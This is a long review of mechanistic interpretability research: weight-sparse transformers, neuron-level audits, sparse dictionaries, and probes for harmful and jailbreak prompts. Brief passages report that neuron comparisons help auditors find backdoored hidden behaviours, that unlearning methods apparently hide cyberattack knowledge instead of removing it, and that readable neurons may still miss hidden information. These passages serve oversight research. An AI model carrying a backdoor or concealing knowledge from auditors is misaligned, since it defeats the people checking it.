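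To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy changed little until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent was using the evidence. Its accuracy could have held steady before that because it relied on memory or because it could find the pattern despite the noise.

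Published explanations also aren't always reliable enough to grade agents against. One paper labeled a head in another small model as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Khan and colleagues avoid both problems in their main test by using programs with known answers and leaving out the indirect-object tasks. In both studies, however, the agents received the relevant components in advance. To explain a failed Haiku prompt, an agent would also have to find the mechanism, which error nodes may hide.

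### Still no estimate from random prompts

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an update to the "about a quarter" figure using randomly drawn prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averages graph scores over 100 prompts, which is a different measure. Its method of dividing active features among layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer, but such scores can improve without anyone being able to explain another prompt. Neuronpedia's users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, but they chose their own prompts, and the count doesn't show how many of the graphs anyone could explain.

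One person could estimate coverage to within about ten percentage points in five working weeks by reading graphs for 100 random prompts, at two hours per graph. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a satisfying explanation and which word of each reply to trace. They would also have to count prompts that are too long for the method as failures, or state that the estimate covers only short prompts.

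## Training a model so that its circuits can be read

Researchers use dictionaries and attribution graphs to try to untangle a model after training. Elhage and colleagues had also suggested training a model to have less superposition. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with small language models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For one simple task, they could draw every connection the model needs. But such models take far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability.

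### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these entries channels and let each neuron connect to only a few. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually from 100% to its final value, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training still calculates an update for it.

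In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This discourages superposition, because a neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels. The researchers can also widen the network to make room for more concepts without adding nonzero weights. They keep one table dense, which adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. Its role is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store the same statistics.

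### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. For example, the model may have to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or track whether a variable contains a set or a string.

For each task, they look for the smallest part of the model that can do it. They work with very small units, called nodes: a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. An optimizer decides which nodes to keep by minimizing

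task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the penalty for each node. The researchers freeze every other node at its average activation over the training data. They usually aim for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's at any given task loss.

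These circuits are sufficient for the tasks, since they work with the rest of the model frozen. Ablating them while leaving everything else running severely reduced performance, which suggests that they are also necessary. This second test is a useful check for backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 small.

But counting edges favors sparse models. If 100 neurons could each read from 100 channels, they would have 10,000 edges in a dense model but only about 100 in a model with 99% of its weights at zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a related problem in vision transformers after some of their weights were removed at the end of training. Their circuits contained far fewer weights only because the models did, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the weights that remained. Sparsity during training may have a different effect, but reading the circuits is better evidence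 of that than counting their edges.

### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model does this as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
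2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's signal as its key, which determines where it attends, and the other signal as its value, which is the information it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the positive or negative signal to the current position, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

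If q is the query, kⱼ the detector's signal at position j and vⱼ the signal for the type of mark, the head's output is

Σ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(qkⱼ) / Σ exp(qkᵢ)

As an invented example, suppose qk is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other positions. The opening mark then gets 99.7% of the attention. If v is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 elsewhere, the output is 0.997 or −0.997.

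The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Unlike the original attribution graphs, it explains why the head attends where it does.

Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on the full range of training data. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so treating it as constant is a good approximation but not exact. One of the head's output nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers had picked it as an especially clear example. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges connecting the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, so it doesn't explain everything these components might do.

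### Two harder circuits, and the share explained

The researchers also studied how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Longer text could therefore cause mistakes by lowering the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected mistake in the full model is strong evidence for the account, but the researchers had simplified the circuit by hand, leaving out 59 attention channels and neurons.

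Their account of how a model tracks a variable's type is less certain. One head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type.

The researchers interpreted circuits in detail for only these three of their 20 tasks. They chose the three because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The 15% figure doesn't measure behavioral coverage, because the researchers wrote the list of tasks themselves. Nobody has estimated what share of ordinary Python code such circuits explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that "large parts" of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The researchers have a nearly complete account of one simple behavior and partial accounts of two more, all in small models. These accounts are much more detailed than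 those Lindsey and colleagues had for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cover far fewer behaviors.

The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, which replaces unimportant activations with real ones from other text. Gao and colleagues found this much harder than replacing them with averages.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

Even if a circuit is necessary and sufficient, its nodes may do something different in the full model. Jacob Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer models trained on simple stories. He mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He also invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10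 nodes for choosing correctly between "she" and "he". The model is unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule from the stories, so pruning had probably built the circuit from parts with other uses.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun whose gender was opposite to that of the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used this shortcut. Those circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences.

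Part of the problem is that pruning shrinks the activations, and the model's final rescaling step then magnifies what is left. A few nodes can therefore seem sufficient when the full model relies on many. Keeping the original scaling made the circuits much larger but helped them generalize in only one of the two models Drori tried.

Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than averages did in most of his tests. He suspects that averages would have been more faithful. He criticizes the pruning method but leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. His objection weakens the comparison of circuit sizes more than the account of the string circuit, which Gao and colleagues also checked by changing individual activations. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which supposedly unimportant nodes to remove, much as Bushnaq and colleagues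 do when they decompose weights.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that the fastest parts of a graphics processor multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these parts perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible parts that can skip zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods would help, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" that the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

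Sparsity also makes models less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

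Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way or to explain existing ones completely. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger dense models. Even that may not work. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

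Because dense models are so much cheaper, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention layer and MLP. If h is the dense model's activation vector and s the sparse model's, a bridge learns an encoder f and a decoder g such that

f(h) ≈ s and g(s) ≈ h

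Training also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and pushes their predictions toward the dense model's.

The researchers tested the bridges between four-layer models. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse model's signal for quote type would change if the string were single-quoted, and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a similar test, a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

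These tests show that some signals in the sparse model correspond to directions that matter in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes those signals with the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that claims that two models share a circuit can depend on the method of comparison. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in short logical proofs. The circuits in a dense version and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

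Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on only a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model, but researchers must already know which behavior they want to explain.

### Cheaper sparsity and new coverage figures

Sparse training from scratch may not be necessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse without worsening its original loss. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse ones:

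W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit with few connections that researchers can ablate separately.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the sparse model. They also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Small circuits still need to be interpreted, and the researchers caution against assuming that each unit has a single meaning.

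Yan and colleagues also tested circuits from both models on four tasks. In the model trained to be sparse, removing the circuit for indirect objects or the one for completing code documentation hardly hurt performance, so those circuits failed the necessity test. This may be partly because they chose the circuits by ranking units by estimated importance, a simpler method than the learned pruning Gao and colleagues used.

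*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) comes closest to giving a coverage figure for a sparse model based on random sampling. The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs. For each weight, a language model read the text most affected by removing it and wrote a rule for when the weight was needed. The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while its opposite could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens and work reliably on new text.

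| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule. Having such a rule is a fairly modest standard, because the rules describe when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

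A model can also have sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and kept only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP. After studying one prompt in detail, they looked for circuits on 15 more. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for this success rate would run from about 68% to nearly 100%. But a few neurons can reproduce a prediction without anyone understanding them, and the test leaves attention running normally. Drori's objection may also apply, because the test sets the other neurons to zero.

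All these successes involve small models or narrow tasks. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to leogao's announcement of the sparse-circuits paper by asking how the approach would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles. Those circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behavior in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to help interpret them.

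## Using the model's own neurons as the list

Sparse training and learned dictionaries both assume that an ordinary model's neurons are too mixed up to read. If that assumption is wrong, neurons would make a much more convenient list than a dictionary. The model's architecture fixes their number, and the list doesn't depend on the random seed used to train a second network. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

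### The low scores of 2023

Two results from 2023 made most neurons look impossible to explain. In an OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each GPT-2 neuron from text on which the neuron was active, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

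These scores measure the explainer as well as the neuron. A neuron could fail the OpenAI test because it has no simple meaning, or because GPT-4 described it badly. The test also covered only when a neuron fires, not how it affects the model's output.

### Recursive generalization

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind about what such evidence means. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons.

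Part of Cammarata's argument concerns the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He also now says that the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

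Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1, keeping the model size and training data the same but adding architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

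This is good evidence that an image classifier can work without many polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained did store features in superposition, so the disagreement is over how closely large networks resemble them.

Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too were expanding to detect related things.

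If superposition is why a neuron has several meanings, someone checking the list can infer almost nothing about the others from knowing one, because a network can combine features in many almost equally good ways. If recursive generalization is the reason, the other meanings should be related to the first, which narrows the search for them.

But the link may be visible only in copies of the model from earlier in training, which outsiders often don't have. People can also easily invent a connection between unrelated things after the fact. A neuron that was seen to grow from "iy" to "do it yourself" during training is therefore much better evidence than a finished neuron whose meanings somebody has connected.

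### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count "poles", of which each neuron has two. The neurons described earlier use ReLU and are never negative, but in many current models a neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, g and u are directions the neuron learned in training, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. The factor SiLU(g·x) acts as a gate. If g·x is 5 and u·x is 3, the activation is about 14.9, and if u·x is −3, it is about −14.9. If g·x is −5 and u·x is 3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.1. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it,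 so the two signs can have different meanings.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes about 1.64 million neurons and 3.28 million poles. Applying the audits' percentages to the whole model gives these numbers:

| Audit result | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 230,000 |
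| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | 66,000 to 131,000 |

The part nobody understands is therefore roughly two to four times the size of the full set of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. Still, the full list is short compared with dictionaries. At one entry a minute, a person could read it in about 27 working years, while the 34-million-entry dictionary would take about 280.

Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how deep in the model a neuron is, how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are on text about the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones include text about other voyages and steam engines, so a strict judge could say the neuron responds to two things.

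The audit tool also makes mistakes in the other direction. It reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, while the neuron often detects that "boat" comes next. Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and he considered only strong activations. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

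The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed. The 2023 figure counted only neurons whose explanations accounted for most of their variation, whereas a pole can have one main job even if its description predicts its strength poorly. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

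### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether neurons are usable units. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has groups of neurons called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

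They first tested how many activations the model needs by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each run. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of only these extreme activations could cover most of what the neuron does.

As with OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by 3%, for example, removing the weak activations would undo almost a full doubling. An average over ordinary text can also hide serious damage to a rare ability. The test measures only how many activations matter, so it would give the same result even if nobody could interpret any of them.

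The researchers next looked at how many different roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later components used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one with by far the largest causal effect, and the rest had a small number of identifiable modes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A safety check would have to find rare modes like that one, because they could be harmful even if the neuron's usual role is not.

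Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron fires on passages about the *Titanic*, a description as broad as "boats" would distinguish them from most other writing, but the test wouldn't show whether the neuron also fires on ferries.

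The accuracy would also mean much less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would have fired in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

A model simulated the neuron by using the description to predict its activation on each token. The researchers then removed the neuron and measured how much of the resulting damage the predicted activations repaired. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. As an invented example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of this were repairable, the predicted activations would repair about 0.058, or 58% of the full damage.

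This test is more demanding than detection because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates as well as whether it does. But it covers one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once, the errors could build up from layer to layer, as they do in a replacement model.

Agents used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. The descriptions therefore identify something that activates each neuron, but they may leave out something else that activates it just as strongly.

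Because all three tests compare a description with the neuron's own behavior, an agent couldn't pass them by remembering a published circuit.

### How many neurons a token needs

The first test used only one model, so it couldn't show whether the result depends on size or architecture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

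Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The other three families of dense models (those that don't use experts) showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
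|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 92.2% figure also leaves out some of the neurons in Goodfire's own model. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes all tokens. inneratom-ai calculates that with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together would have given the same loss with only 12% kept.

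The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it may respond to a narrow range of text because that is all it receives. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is routing.

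These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a larger model could use more legible neurons at once. But they show that a readable list can still leave a very large amount to read for each prompt. The largest Qwen3 model needed 187,000 neurons. If 3% of those were not understood, about 5,600 unexplained neurons would be active on every token. The other 181,000 would have descriptions, but a person would still have to work out what they do together.

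### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program examined neurons from the output side. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) responds to three common objections to studying neurons.

The most familiar objection is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply that a neuron may make the same contribution even when the inputs look unrelated. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, in each case by adding "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, so it misses what the two cases have in common.

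In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That rate is low, but the test is narrower than the original objection because it only counts concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron that contributed one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others could pass it. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

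A second objection is that models change how they represent concepts from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. The researchers tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds widely, an auditor could use one vocabulary for neurons at many depths.

The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could follow how the model recalls it. No single entry on the list would contain the fact, though, which would be a problem for someone hoping to find a piece of dangerous knowledge by looking for its neuron.

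### Neurons as detectors and in audits

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without labeled examples, based on the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and what they contribute to the output.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much like the dictionary entries in the first-letter experiments. The neurons steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did.

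The researchers also compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. They looked for neurons whose roles had changed in models with hidden behaviors, such as a backdoor that only a particular trigger sets off. The comparison helped an auditor find such behaviors, but it requires access to both versions of the model and might miss a behavior that was already present before fine-tuning.

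Another case study examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped show how. This was a practical success, and it did not require a complete list.

### Superposition outside the neurons

A model may still use superposition elsewhere even if nearly every MLP neuron is readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

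The residual stream needs much more compression. In Qwen3-32B, 1.64 million neurons write to a residual stream with 5,120 entries, or 320 neurons per entry, so their output directions have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both the residual stream and the MLPs would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is further evidence, because it found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. One would expect more pieces if the MLPs were computing with many more features than neurons.

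This position would explain why neurons can look easy to interpret while researchers still find dictionaries useful for the residual stream. It would also limit what a list of neurons could rule out. Even if no neuron on the list hides information from the user, an attention head might, or a direction in the residual stream that many neurons produce together.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough on their own either. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects to need parameter decomposition for attention and another kind of tool for the residual stream.

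### When almost every part has a label

A high score for individual neurons can still leave most circuits partly unexplained. Suppose that researchers understand 97% of a model's units, which is the share of poles in the Qwen3-32B audits with one main job or two related ones. If a circuit uses 50 units, and whether one is understood is independent of the others, the chance that researchers understand all of them is

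0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

So about 78% of such circuits would contain at least one unit that nobody understands, and the average circuit would contain 1.5 such units. Researchers would fully understand 13% of the circuits if they understood 96% of the units, or 36% if they understood 98%. To fully understand 90% of the circuits, they would have to understand about 99.8% of the units.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because units that are hard to understand may tend to occur together, for example in the same layer or in circuits for the same difficult task. In the extreme case, where each circuit's units are either all understood or all unexplained, 97% of circuits would be fully understood. The other 3% would not be understood at all, and they might include the circuits that a safety check is meant to examine.

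A missing unit may have little effect on the result. But even labels for all 50 units wouldn't by themselves explain how the circuit works. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, knowing that some heads copy names doesn't explain how they select the right one.

Several critics similarly distinguish between having readable neurons and understanding the model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thinks the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate is compatible with the audits, because someone could know the main job of almost every neuron and still know very little about how the neurons produce a model's behavior.

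Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his objection that the work stretches the meaning of "readable". Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

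Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its business depends on people being able to understand models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, including Goodfire. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their research, is one of Goodfire's backers.

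This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes replication by people without a stake in the company more valuable. So far, inneratom-ai has tested how many neurons a model needs, not whether anyone can say what those neurons do. A planned second study will label neurons independently to test the 90% figure.

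## Which endpoint research teams now pursue

In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic shifted from trying to understand whole models to problems they could make progress on sooner. Neither team adopted behavioral coverage or a complete list of features as its goal. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on weight-sparse transformers, still argues for full understanding. Goodfire's neuron results would make full understanding easier to reach if they hold up.

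A team could drop the goal of full understanding because it is impossible, because it would come too slowly to help make the intended AI systems safe, or because researchers can do what matters without it. People often treat these reasons as one, although they need different evidence. Faster tools, for example, would address the concern about speed but wouldn't show that anyone needs the result.

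### Dictionaries against a simple probe

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They reduced the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want something harmful, including prompts that use a jailbreak. They published the results in March 2025.

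The researchers compared two kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B: linear probes, which can use the whole activation vector, and sparse probes, which can use only a few dictionary entries. They expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The score was the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

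The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

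The researchers also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. Its score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than the original probe's, so it would rank about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. This result matters most for enumerative safety because it suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, where someone reading the list of entries would never see it.

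The experiment was a difficult test of whether dictionaries are useful. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so nothing could have clearly beaten it, and it had labeled examples to learn from. The dictionary also helped to clean the data. One entry separated harmful from harmless prompts by detecting question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Removing such clues presumably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect dictionary should beat a linear probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

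Other researchers got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but not consistently. The simpler methods could also find flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found dictionaries slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

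Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to give dictionary research lower priority, though they expected dictionaries to remain useful for investigating puzzling behavior. They also doubted that a model has a set of "true concepts" that researchers could find with a dictionary.

### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

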